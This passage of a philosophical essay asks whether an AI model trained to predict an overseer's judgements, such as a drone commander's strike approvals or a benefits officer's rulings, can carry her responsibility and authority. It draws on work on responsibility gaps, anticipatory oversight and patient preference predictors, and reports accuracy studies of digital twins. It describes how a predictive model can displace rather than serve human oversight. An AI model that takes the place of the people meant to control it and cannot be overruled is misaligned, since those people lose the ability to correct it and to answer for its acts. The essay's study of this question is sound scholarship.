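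People still have to choose in these cases. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks they can do so by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. A commander might decide never to approve a risky strike near a clinic. A model trained on her earlier decisions might put the probability that she would approve such a strike at 54%, and with a cut-off of 50% it would approve the strike. The estimate may fairly summarise her earlier decisions, but the cut-off has replaced her commitment. One remedy Kozlovski mentions is for systems to detect such cases and pass them to a human, which would return some of the hardest decisions to the commander.

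### Who understands the model and will answer for it

Tracing follows a familiar way of assigning blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible because they chose, while sober, to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to systems that many people design and use. At least one of these people must be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

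The commander is used to answering for strikes, but she may know nothing about the model. She can say that she decided the cases in front of her and that nobody told her she was also deciding thousands of others. If she agreed to the training, she is closer to the driver who chose to drink, but that driver knew what alcohol does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A commander whose only contribution was a log of approvals can't answer these questions.

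The engineer who trained the model understands it much better, and knows how often it disagreed with the officer in tests and perhaps that it had few examples of strikes in fog. But the army asked for a model that decides as the officer would. If she would have approved the strike on the truck, the engineer can say that the model worked and the mistake was the officer's. If she would have refused it, the engineer can point to the error rate that the army accepted. A weapons engineer can't normally excuse a wrongful killing by saying that a respected officer would have done the same, but modelling the overseer makes this excuse available.

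Tracing requires an individual human, so the army doesn't qualify, even though it chose to use the model and can pay compensation and change its rules. The obvious candidate is the general who signed the order. The general may fully accept that others will blame whoever signed and still wrongly believe that a model which matched the commander in 96% of tests is as good as having her there. The general can then say that the engineers vouched for the model and that the standards came from one of the army's best officers.

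Everyone in this story may be honest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in a similar case, where programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take care, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The programmers meet one half of the tracing condition and the commanders meet the other, but nobody meets both.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This would provide someone to blame, and might make that person test the model more carefully before signing. But signing doesn't give the person any understanding of the model, and Kozlovski notes that naming somebody as responsible isn't enough for tracing. The person also needs suitable training and a practical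 way to act on the responsibility. For the commander's drones, this might be the commander or another officer who has studied the model's failures and can suspend it at any hour.

The commander still has a connection to the model's decisions that this officer lacks. Kozlovski distinguishes between being open to blame for a decision, being able to explain it, and what philosophers call attributability, which means that the decision reflects one's own values. In one of Kozlovski's examples, a personnel manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system, not knowing that the system is biased against Black women. The bias isn't evidence of the manager's values. If the commander's model turns out to approve strikes more readily in one ethnic group's villages, it may well have learned this from her. That would be a reason to re-examine her past decisions, and perhaps to blame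 her for some of them, but it wouldn't show that she made the model's decisions.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think the whole problem is a mistake. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies can already assign responsibility for autonomous weapons through the chain of command. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard thinks that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea of these weapons and that they aren't morally problematic in principle. One could also say that some deaths are accidents for which nobody is to blame. Matthias takes this view of an accident in which a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and he accepts that society bears the loss.

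Schulzke's answer seems right for many strikes. An officer who sends the drones to a road full of civilians is still responsible if the model approves the strike. The accident view is harder to accept, because nobody chose a storm on Mars, whereas somebody chose to let a model approve killings and decided how many errors were acceptable. But both views point to the people who set up and used the system, and neither gives a reason to hold the commander responsible just because the model imitates her.

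Even if there is always someone to blame, the system may be too dangerous to use. Veluwenkamp and the philosopher Frank Hindriks have argued for more attention to control gaps, which exist when people lack the control needed to keep a system's risks morally acceptable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the same term to the Tesla, whose driver had stopped acting on his plan to arrive safely, which the car couldn't carry out for him.

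A control gap can exist without a responsibility gap. A general might study the model thoroughly and take full responsibility for it, then deploy it even though it wrongly approves one strike in twenty. Everyone would know whom to blame, but the wrongful strikes would still happen. Another army might have a model that makes fewer mistakes than any of its officers, but nobody who takes responsibility for those mistakes. A good model of a careful commander is more likely to solve the first army's problem than the second's.

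### Oversight exercised in advance

Baum and Laux's taxonomy left room for a human who sets limits beforehand. They have since developed that idea with two others in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which makes the best case that someone who doesn't review individual decisions can still answer for them.

One example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. But if she only checks the overall pattern afterwards, she can be too late. Over a week, the secretary might decline a series of meetings for good reasons, and she might then find that most were requests from students she is supposed to supervise.

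So before the secretary starts work, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the job, what the secretary may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle what to do, and when the secretary must hand a case back to her. After the secretary acts, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She learns from the students' missed meetings that she cares about supervision more than her instructions indicated, and she changes the next version to reflect this.

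Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's worry about whose reasons a system tracks. The head of the group has a duty to supervise these particular students because of her position, so the reasons in her agenda are hers even if the underlying moral considerations apply to everyone. They accept that this answer works only where someone holds such a role.

Their argument about responsibility has three premises. People have duties, which come with their roles, to guard against the harm their activities may do to others. An agenda sets out the reasons that a person's role gives her. For someone who deploys an AI agent, guarding against harm consists of writing, inspecting and revising the agenda. So a person who does this properly is carrying out her duty, and she should answer for harm by reference to the agenda. Her responsibility depends on whether the agenda protected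 what her role required her to protect and whether she inspected the results often enough, not on whether she foresaw a particular message.

They call the resulting responsibility strict moral answerability, an idea Kiener had developed earlier. The person owes an explanation to those the harm affected, whether or not she was at fault. She may be able to justify what happened, or admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

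The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for harm they had no opportunity to avoid in the situation. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. A person who takes precautions is already responding to the reasons against the harm, even if she can't foresee the form it will take. If the secretary leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have predicted, the head of the group still owes her collaborator an explanation.

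The maker of the software secretary may also be answerable for the harm if the software failed to follow a sound agenda. Baum and colleagues don't think this makes the head of the group less answerable, since two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Their account doesn't settle who should pay compensation.

The third premise is the hardest to accept for drones. Baum and colleagues designed their account for agents that take many small actions with no clear point at which to intervene, whereas a strike is a single grave act with an obvious point to intervene just before it. Guarding against the death of a farm worker may well require somebody to look at the truck. An agenda could require this by making the drone hand back every case that might involve civilians, but the commander would then be back at her screen for much of the night.

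### Whether training a model of oneself sets an agenda

The commander's two years of decisions resemble an agenda in some ways. She made them in advance, in her official role, and they shape what the drones may do. She could claim to have put more thought into them than most people put into written instructions.

But an agenda has to state reasons, and her log contains only answers. Baum and colleagues require an agenda to keep the structure of the reasons, including which considerations can override others. They say a mechanism fails this requirement if it hides the considerations behind an opaque optimisation target, even if it decides every case correctly. A model trained to match her approvals is almost exactly this kind of mechanism.

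The log also makes inspection and revision difficult. The head of the research group can compare a declined meeting with what she wrote about students, but the commander can compare an approved strike only with her present opinion of it. If she wants the model to be more careful near clinics, she has no written instruction to edit, so engineers would have to relabel old cases or collect new ones, retrain the model, and check that it hadn't become more permissive elsewhere.

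A person who writes an agenda commits to it. When the commander refused a strike two winters ago, she was deciding about that strike and may not have known she was making policy. If the army had told her about the model beforehand, and she had removed the decisions she regretted from the log, the log would be closer to an agenda.

An army could fix much of this by giving her a written agenda to maintain and using the model to apply it in ordinary cases. She would read the model's approvals every week, amend the agenda and suspend the model when the approvals diverged from the agenda. On Baum and colleagues' account, she would then be answerable because of the agenda and her work on it.

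The agenda would also give her more to tell the farm workers' families than that a model had predicted her approval.

Baum and colleagues add that if existing technology can't meet their requirements for a high-risk system, people should postpone using the system. They think the record of AI agents in use so far suggests that the technology can't meet them.

### If the overseer is an emulation

A computer emulation of the commander's mind might be a plausible candidate for blame, although the model itself has not been one so far. Sparrow ruled out the machine because nobody could punish it, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes this objection as the lack of an "appropriate subject of punishment". An emulation might be an appropriate subject if it understood what a death is and could regret having approved one. It would meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions if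 its deliberation responded to reasons and it accepted that deliberation as its own.

If so, responsibility for the strike on the truck could rest with the emulation, but the commander still wouldn't be in control. The emulation would be like a deputy who shares her memories up to the day of the scan. After that it would see cases she never saw, and after a thousand strikes it might be harsher or gentler than she was.

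People don't normally punish someone for a crime she would have committed if she had been there. So the overseer probably isn't to blame for the model's decisions, even on the first night, when the two would still have agreed about nearly everything. She might be responsible for agreeing to the scan, if she knew what the army wanted it for, just as a drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drink.

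Whether the army could then claim human control would depend on whether the emulation counts as human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require human agents and don't consider this case. If an emulation with the commander's understanding and conscience counts, a person of a sort approves each strike. If the emulation behaves like her but understands nothing, it is only a very accurate predictor, and someone else has to meet the tracing condition.

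The army could also shape the emulation's decisions by restoring it to its original state every morning so that it never tired of the work, or by running fifty copies and deleting any that refused too many strikes. Fischer and Ravizza don't hold people responsible for choices that others produced in them by manipulation. The more thoroughly the army shaped the emulation's decisions, the less it could blame the emulation, and the stronger the case would be for blaming the officers who shaped them.

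## Whether a predicted judgement carries the authority of the person predicted

Suppose the army has dealt with the problem of responsibility: a general has studied the model of the commander, can suspend it at any time and will answer for what it does. Suppose also that on every strike the model gives exactly the answer the commander would have given. Its approvals might still lack the authority that hers had, just as China's "virtual commander" doesn't have a general's authority, however well it imitates a general.

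The army would reply that she would have approved the strike anyway. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about how much a claim like that can justify, mostly when discussing governments and hospital patients.

### Agreements that nobody made

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would agree to live by if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or convictions. Nobody has ever made such an agreement. Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

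Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player can point out that the second would have agreed before the game to a rule that hands played with a short deck are thrown in, but Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to how fair the rule is. If the second player could show that the rule was unfair, there would be no further argument to answer.

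"She would have approved" may work in the same way, as shorthand for the reasons in favour of the strike: the truck carried mortars, the road was empty and the law allowed it. Those reasons then justify the strike, if anything does. The prediction is some evidence that they are good reasons, since a careful officer would have found them sufficient. That evidence may be strong, but the opinion of an equally careful stranger would be equally strong evidence.

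Dworkin also imagines the owner of a painting who would have sold it for $100 on Monday, then learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court couldn't fairly force her to sell at that price on Wednesday. Relying on a model frozen last winter is unfair in the same way, because it binds the commander to what she would have accepted before she learned what she knows now. A perfect model avoids this problem because it reflects her current knowledge.

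One of Dworkin's examples better supports the army's case. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would consent. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at that moment and in those circumstances. The perfect model's approvals also match what the commander would have said at the time. But the doctor could not ask the man, whereas the army can ask the commander, who is awake in the next building. A correct prediction would do little to excuse a surgeon who operated on a sleeping patient he could have woken and asked.

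In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) defends hypothetical agreement against Dworkin, but separates whether a principle is legitimate from whether anyone may enforce it. On this view, a principle can be legitimate because idealised people would choose it in conditions that removed irrelevant influences, but their hypothetical choice doesn't allow the state to force it on anybody. If a stranger weeds your garden and then demands $25 because you would have agreed to that price, he has no right to take the money, even if he is correct.

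Stark writes about the consent of the people the state coerces, and the benefits officer isn't one of them. But an office that collected a debt because she would have approved the demand would be reasoning much as the gardener did. Stark's argument gives more support to written rules. A ministry might defend a hardship rule by showing that reasonable people would accept it without knowing whether they would ever be overpaid. Modelling the officer wouldn't help the ministry show this, because a faithful model preserves the personal quirks that the idealisation is supposed to remove.

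In *Hypothetical Consent*, Enoch (2017) distinguishes two things people may want when they ask for their autonomy to be respected. One is for what happens to them to fit their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. The other is to have the final say, which he calls sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can matter for nonalienation, but it is no substitute for having the final say. This explains why the transfusion seems acceptable and the forced sale doesn't. It also suggests that a perfect model could give the commander drones that behave in a way she could recognise as her own, but not the final say over a strike she never heard about.

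### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

When hospital patients can't decide for themselves, a relative or other surrogate usually has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question, about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should follow that decision. A better predictor helps answer only the counterfactual question.

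Relatives who decide for a patient often misjudge what the patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which surrogates misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of hypothetical cases. Many surrogates also feel guilty afterwards and doubt that they chose correctly. Some patients have nobody to ask.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments, work out how the answers vary with traits such as age, sex and religion, and use the results to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Doctors could discuss the estimate with the family, or treat it as a default that the family would need a compelling reason to override.

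In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest training a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might show that she would want it. They also report that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. An early personalised predictor has since predicted what patients want about as well as relatives usually do.

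### Evidence of a choice and the choice itself

Critics object that statistics about a person, however accurate, are not that person's decision. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, tests this objection with a case that nobody advocates. A patient has refused extensive palliative care in writing, but the hospital gives it to her because 99.94% of people with her characteristics want it.

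Her complaint is surprisingly hard to state. People can be wrong about their own preferences, so the hospital may be more likely than her own document to give her what she wants. Sharadin compares the case to a lawsuit over a car hit by a blue bus. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city, but most American courts would still want some evidence about the particular bus. Sharadin is inclined to doubt that predicting a patient's preference from her age and education disrespects her by treating that preference as a product of those traits. A guest can bring wine because the host listens to public radio, and public radio listeners tend to prefer wine, without denying that the host formed her own tastes.

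The wine example doesn't seem to settle the hospital case, because the host can leave the bottle unopened, whereas the patient had already made a decision and the hospital took it away from her. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, explain that an advance directive is evidence of what a patient would choose but is also "performative", because the patient makes a choice by signing it. A prediction can also be excellent evidence of what she would choose, but it isn't an act by her or anyone else.

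Training the predictor on the patient's own words addresses the complaint about demographics, but the result is still a prediction. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that delivering the right treatment isn't the same as respecting a patient's autonomy, and would justify these tools on other grounds, such as the relief they bring to relatives. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), the predictor's supporters reply that respect comes in degrees. They say doctors should follow a competent patient's current choice or, if there is none, an advance directive, then the values they can infer, and only then their own view of the patient's interests.

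*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that if autonomy means making one's own decision, neither a relative's guess nor a computer's provides it. That is a fair defence of predictors in hospitals, but it doesn't carry over to the drones, because the model of the commander replaces the commander herself, who was never incapacitated. On the supporters' own ranking, the army should ask her first, and follow a written instruction from her if asking would take too long. It should use a prediction only when it has neither her answer nor a written instruction, as might happen with a missile seconds away from a ship.

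Another reason for hospitals to care about the patient's preferences is that the body is the patient's own, so even a strange preference counts. Armies don't have this reason to care about the commander's preferences. Her authority is over other people's lives, and the army gave it to her so that she would decide well on their behalf. Nobody is wronged when a drone does something she wouldn't have liked, unless it was also a bad strike. How closely the drone follows her judgement matters for the people in the truck only as far as that judgement is good.

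### Acting for the right reasons

A strike can be good and still seem wrong because of how the decision came about. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country goes to war with them for a just cause, he enlists and kills only soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Most people think something is wrong with sending him, even though a decent soldier would have fired the same shots. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that autonomous weapons have a similar defect, because a machine doesn't act for reasons at all and so can't kill for good ones.

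This objection applies even to a model that predicts the commander's judgements perfectly, so if it is sound, greater accuracy doesn't give the predictions her authority. She refused a strike near the school for the sake of the children. The model outputs the same answer because its training made refusal the most probable one.

The usual reply is that people judge officials by their conduct. John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing, whether they act out of duty or in the hope of payment. A benefits officer who spares poor families only because she wants a promotion sends them the same letters as a kind officer would, and the families have no complaint. The racist soldier may trouble people partly because they expect him to behave badly once nobody is watching, which is a worry about his future conduct.

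But courts do sometimes examine an official's reasons. English judges have long used the example of a school that dismisses a teacher for having red hair. The dismissal is unlawful even if another head teacher would have dismissed her for incompetence. In such cases, courts ask whether the official relied on relevant considerations. Engineers can test this in a model, at least roughly, for example by changing only the claimant's name in a file and checking whether the answer changes. Such tests don't show whether the model cares about the claimant, but courts don't require officials to care.

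Earp and colleagues make a related reply to critics who say that a predictor can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Suppose a sister reports that the patient told her last month that he wouldn't want a ventilator, but she doesn't know why. Doctors would accept her report, so they shouldn't demand more of software. This argument works well for the patient, because he had reasons even if his sister can't repeat them. But the commander never thought about tonight's truck, so there were no reasons to report.

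The conduct reply seems strong for overpaid benefits, where the families mainly need correct and fair decisions. It is weaker for killing, if the critics are right that a person's death should matter to whoever decides on it. Even then, a large enough difference in civilian deaths might outweigh the objection.

### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority seems to favour the model. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. The instructions then replace your own weighing of those reasons. For example, two neighbours who take a dispute to an arbitrator can't ignore the ruling just because they still disagree about who was right, since they went to the arbitrator to settle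 that.

A drone crew might comply with the law more often by obeying the perfect model than by second-guessing it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the same argument applied to beliefs. If a system is more reliable than you are, adding your own opinion to its answer tends to make you less accurate. Lange nevertheless thinks people should treat the answer as one strong reason among others. They should normally defer, but not if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system has shown recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably didn't use. A scout who watched farm workers climb into the truck has such evidence.

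Being reliable about what is true doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide what happens. A meteorologist may know better than you whether you should fly tomorrow, but can't ground your plane. The model also has trouble meeting a condition Raz set in *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), that an instruction can bind people only if it is, or at least claims to be, somebody's view of how they should behave. The commander has no view about tonight's truck, though the general thinks crews should obey the model. So if the crew has to obey, it is because of the general's order, and the general could have given the same order about a model of anybody.

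Raz later added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is one example. Critics who say that only a human may decide to kill are in effect putting killing in this category, though a human decision would then benefit the victim as well as the person deciding.

### Explaining a decision that nobody made

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that members of a political community must be able to work out whether those with power over them have a right to it and use it by proper procedures. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the individuals they affect. A perfectly accurate model could fail this requirement if nobody outside the benefits office could verify its accuracy.

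If the office published its test results and explained who chose the model, the public would learn a good deal about how it uses its power. A woman who has to repay €4,000 would also want to know why her illness didn't count, and she can't learn that from being told that the officer would have approved.

A language model could write the woman a reason for its answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a predictor might cite an email in which a patient, upset by a friend's father's stroke, wrote that he would never want to live in that state. The family can check the email and decide how much it proves. The benefits model might similarly cite eleven cases of short illness in which the officer had demanded repayment. The woman could dispute this reason, although it might not be what produced the model's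 answer.

Human officials also invent reasons after they decide, but an officer who gives a reason can be asked about it and may have to apply it in the next case. If she says that illnesses lasting under three months never count, another claimant can insist that she follow the same rule. The office could accept the same obligation for reasons the model generates, but its managers would then be adopting those reasons as policy and would have to read them first.

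### Whose judgement a group model carries

A chatbot's learned reward model predicts the judgements of raters rather than those of a single officer. A company hired these raters, and the people affected by the chatbot never authorised them. Unelected people can still have authority, as juries do. But the law gives juries their power, selects them by a public procedure and lets each side challenge their members, and none of this applies to raters.

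Even if companies recruited raters more fairly, someone would still have to decide how to combine their answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this is a moral choice, as are the choices of whose opinions count and how to measure them. Developers sometimes turn to public preferences to avoid taking sides in moral philosophy, but Baum and Slavkovik think the developers are still making a moral decision this way, and that it is harder to see.

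Suppose the benefits office asks raters to compare three ways of treating an overpaid family: demand immediate repayment, accept instalments, or waive the debt. Of the raters, 55% prefer immediate repayment to instalments, and instalments to a waiver. The other 45% like instalments best, then a waiver, then immediate repayment. If the office shows them every pair equally often, immediate repayment wins 55% of its comparisons. Instalments win 72.5% of theirs, because they win 45% of the time against immediate repayment and every time against a waiver.

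The standard formula for learned reward models therefore gives instalments the highest score, although most raters prefer immediate repayment. If the office removes the waiver from the list, immediate repayment comes first, even though no rater ranked the waiver top. Neither result misrepresents the raters, but the office determined the outcome, perhaps without noticing, when it chose which options to show them.

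The question put to a group can matter just as much. Suppose a model predicts the judgement of a panel of three officers, who may approve a strike only if the target is military and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Adams thinks both conditions hold. Baker thinks the target is military but the harm excessive. Cole thinks the harm acceptable but the target civilian. Two of the three would therefore refuse the strike. But two think the target is military and two think the harm is acceptable, so a model that predicts the majority's view on each condition will approve it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and even perfectly accurate predictions of each officer's views wouldn't resolve it.

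These choices would also arise in the "democracy-in-the-loop" from Christiano's essay on Arbital, where the predicted answers would be those of a whole electorate. An election confers power as well as showing what the public wants. An opinion poll doesn't confer power, so even a perfect one wouldn't entitle the leading candidate to take office without an election.

However, governments already make thousands of decisions a year that nobody votes on, and a predicted electorate might follow public opinion more closely than a ministry does. The public could also hold a real referendum on whether to adopt the system, the counting method and the list of permitted questions. The referendum would give the system some democratic authority. Voters would need to be able to repeal the system.

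### Changing her mind, hearing appeals and resigning

The commander could withdraw her approval at any time before the drone fired. A perfect model would reproduce many of her changes of mind because, as Christiano notes, its predictions can change with the circumstances if it knows about them. But it can't reproduce her power to overrule it. Suppose she announces that there will be no more strikes at night, and the model predicts that she would approve one. She keeps her authority, with the model as her tool, only if the army follows her announcement rather than the prediction.

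Earp and colleagues hold that a medical predictor should aim at a patient's deeper values instead of the exact choice the patient would make. For example, they think doctors needn't follow a patient's predicted refusal of a drip if it comes from a morbid fear of needles and the drip fits everything else the patient wants. This is humane in a hospital, and engineers might use the same reasoning to side with the model over the commander. But somebody in the army would then have to decide which of the commander's refusals didn't reflect her deeper values, and that person would have more power over the drones than she did.

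A model can deal with part of an appeal. If a claimant sends in a medical certificate, the benefits model can predict what the officer would say after reading it. It could also ask for a missing document, if its designers allowed for that. But people also appeal because they think the officer is unfair, and a perfect model of her would reproduce any unfairness of hers. They need a different judge, either a person or perhaps a model of another officer, and somebody with the power to make the office follow the decision.

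A model can easily reproduce the officer's refusal of a single case by answering no. It might also predict that she would stand aside because she knows the family, provided it can pass the file to someone else. Resignation is much harder to reproduce. In March 2003 Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned because she believed that invading Iraq without a further UN resolution would be unlawful. A model trained on her earlier advice would have had no examples of resignation to learn from. A perfect model might have predicted hers, but the ministry would have lost nothing by ignoring the prediction and asking the model for more advice.

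## Experiments on how well models reproduce a person's judgement

No current model reproduces a person's judgement perfectly, but researchers have measured how close models come. They usually ask people hundreds of questions, have a language model answer as each person would, and count how many answers match. Most of the questions are about politics, work or shopping, which are very different from decisions like whether to approve a drone strike, but these studies provide the best available figures on how accurately models reproduce a person's judgement.

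### Simulating a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games, which showed how often people give the same answer twice.

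In the latest version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant said and imitates that person. The researchers withheld the participant's answers to the 150 survey questions used for testing. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to those questions. The right-hand column below divides each result by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

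| Basis for the predicted answer | Matches the person's answer | As a share of 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same material, with the fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

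The interviews raised accuracy by nine percentage points, while demographic facts alone did little better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews didn't have to be long, since the model still matched 67.1% of answers after the researchers randomly deleted four-fifths of each transcript. The transcript contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave the model something to infer the answer from for roughly another four in ten.

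The model did much worse on the games, which involved choices such as how much money to share with a stranger. Given the interview and the survey answers, its predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas assuming that everybody makes the average choice gives an error of 0.28. The participants were fairly consistent, since their own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 and correlated at 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's tendency to choose whatever earns the most money, and suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake.

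This is a reason to prefer the commander's log to an interview with her. The log records decisions she made when the consequences were real, although it contains much less information than an interview could about anything except strikes.

### Scoring a model against the person's own consistency

The right-hand column of the table gives normalised accuracy, on the principle that nobody should expect a model to reproduce answers that the person herself wouldn't repeat. The first version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for its figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was also normalised, so the model's answers matched people's actual answers less than 85% of the time.

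Suppose the army shows the commander 1,000 old requests without reminding her what she decided, and she gives the same answer as before to 800 of them. The model matches her original answers in 680 cases. Dividing 68% by 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 85%, but the model still differs from her original answer in 320 of the 1,000 cases.

Some of those 320 are cases that she might have decided differently on another day. Suppose she has a settled view on 600 of the requests and decides the other 400 at random. If she judged them all again, she would repeat her decision on all 600 and on about 200 of the rest, or 800 in total. A model can't match more than about half of the random decisions either. So if it matches 680 decisions in total, it gets about 480 of the settled cases right and 120 wrong. It would then score 85% (680 out of 800) despite contradicting one in five of her settled views.

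A model can also get this score without any information about her. If she approved 680 of the 1,000 requests, a model that approves everything matches her decision 680 times. Its normalised accuracy is 85%, and all 320 of its mistakes are approvals of strikes she refused.

The table has the same problem, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a model closes. With the interview and the survey answers, the model closes 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or about two-thirds, which is a good result but less impressive than 92%.

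A model's accuracy can, however, exceed the person's self-consistency. Suppose the commander has no coin-toss cases, but on any request she gives her usual answer 89% of the time and slips the other 11%. Two of her answers to the same request will then agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A model that always gives her usual answer would match her 89% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 111%. This model would represent her standards better than she does on an average day, which is what defenders of modelled overseers hope for. To tell whether they have such a model, engineers would need to ask her about each case more than twice.

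### Digital twins and new questions

In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues published the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions, which made such imitations of individuals, or digital twins, easier to study. The first twins built from these answers had a normalised accuracy of 88% on questions held back from the same survey.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. 1,784 people took part, and the researchers specified 164 outcomes in advance.

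Each twin, a model given hundreds of a person's other answers, was scored on how close its answers were to the person's own. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. On average the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of other answers therefore made almost no difference on this measure.

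The difference between full and demographic twins was larger for the correlation across people, which measures whether people who rate something higher than others have twins that do the same. This correlation averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, where 1 would be perfect. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

A twin can look much better if researchers calculate the correlation across questions instead. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds of correlation separately. Nearly everyone rates theft as worse than lateness, so a twin that does the same will correlate with almost any participant's answers, even if it has no information about that participant. A model of the commander could similarly have a high correlation because it reproduces officers' general tendency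 to approve strikes on rocket launchers more readily than strikes on trucks.

Park and colleagues have since repeated some of these tests with Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, it agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation 75% of the time. When it had the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. So it is no longer true in general that twins are barely distinguishable from one another.

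But the survey questions were on much the same subjects as the material the model had read, while many of the questions in the 19 studies were on new subjects. The improvement is probably due partly to better models and partly to easier questions, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributed. The commander's model likewise has an easier task on an ordinary night, when the requests resemble those in her log, than when a new kind of request arrives.

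### Why a model can match a group and miss the individuals

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of people will answer surveys, without using interviews or individual records. It does not predict what any particular person thinks. On questions the researchers had held back, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure had been used for every group.

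A model's errors about individuals can cancel out across a group. Suppose 1,000 officers consider the same strike and 600 would approve it. A model that picks 600 officers at random and predicts that only those 600 will approve gets the group's approval rate exactly right, but it predicts only about 52% of the officers' decisions correctly, barely better than chance. A model that predicts all 1,000 will approve gets 60% of the decisions right but overstates the approval rate by 40 percentage points.

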